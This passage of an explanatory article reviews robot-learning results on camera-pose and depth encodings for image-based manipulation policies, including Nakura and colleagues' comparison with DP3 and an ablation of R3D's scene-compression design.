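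In simulation, the extra numbers improved three image policies on all six tasks, by 10 to 12 points on average. They also improved both policies tested on a real UR5 arm, but the size of that benefit is very uncertain because each setting had only 21 trials.

The six numbers identify a line of sight but not how far along it the surface lies. Nakura and colleagues added that distance by using depth to give each image patch a 3D position in the robot's frame. With randomly placed cameras, their policy averaged 63.5% over three simulated tasks, compared with 43.4% for a version that received the lines of sight. (For one task, opening a cabinet, the score measures how far the door opened.) Their policy also did better on a real robot that had to open microwaves, with 30 trials per policy.

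Nakura and colleagues also compared their policy with DP3 on the cabinet task. Training with randomly placed cameras instead of fixed ones lowered DP3's score only from 50.9% to 43.9%, so its point clouds gave it some protection. But the score of their image-based policy fell even less, from 69.1% to 64.4%, and stayed far ahead even though DP3 was given a perfect outline of the cabinet.

Their experiments also support one of R3D's main design choices, which is to avoid compressing the scene into a single summary before the decoder. When they did compress it, the average over the three tasks fell from 63.5% to below 40%. With fixed cameras the drop was smaller, between 9 and 14 points on the cabinet task.
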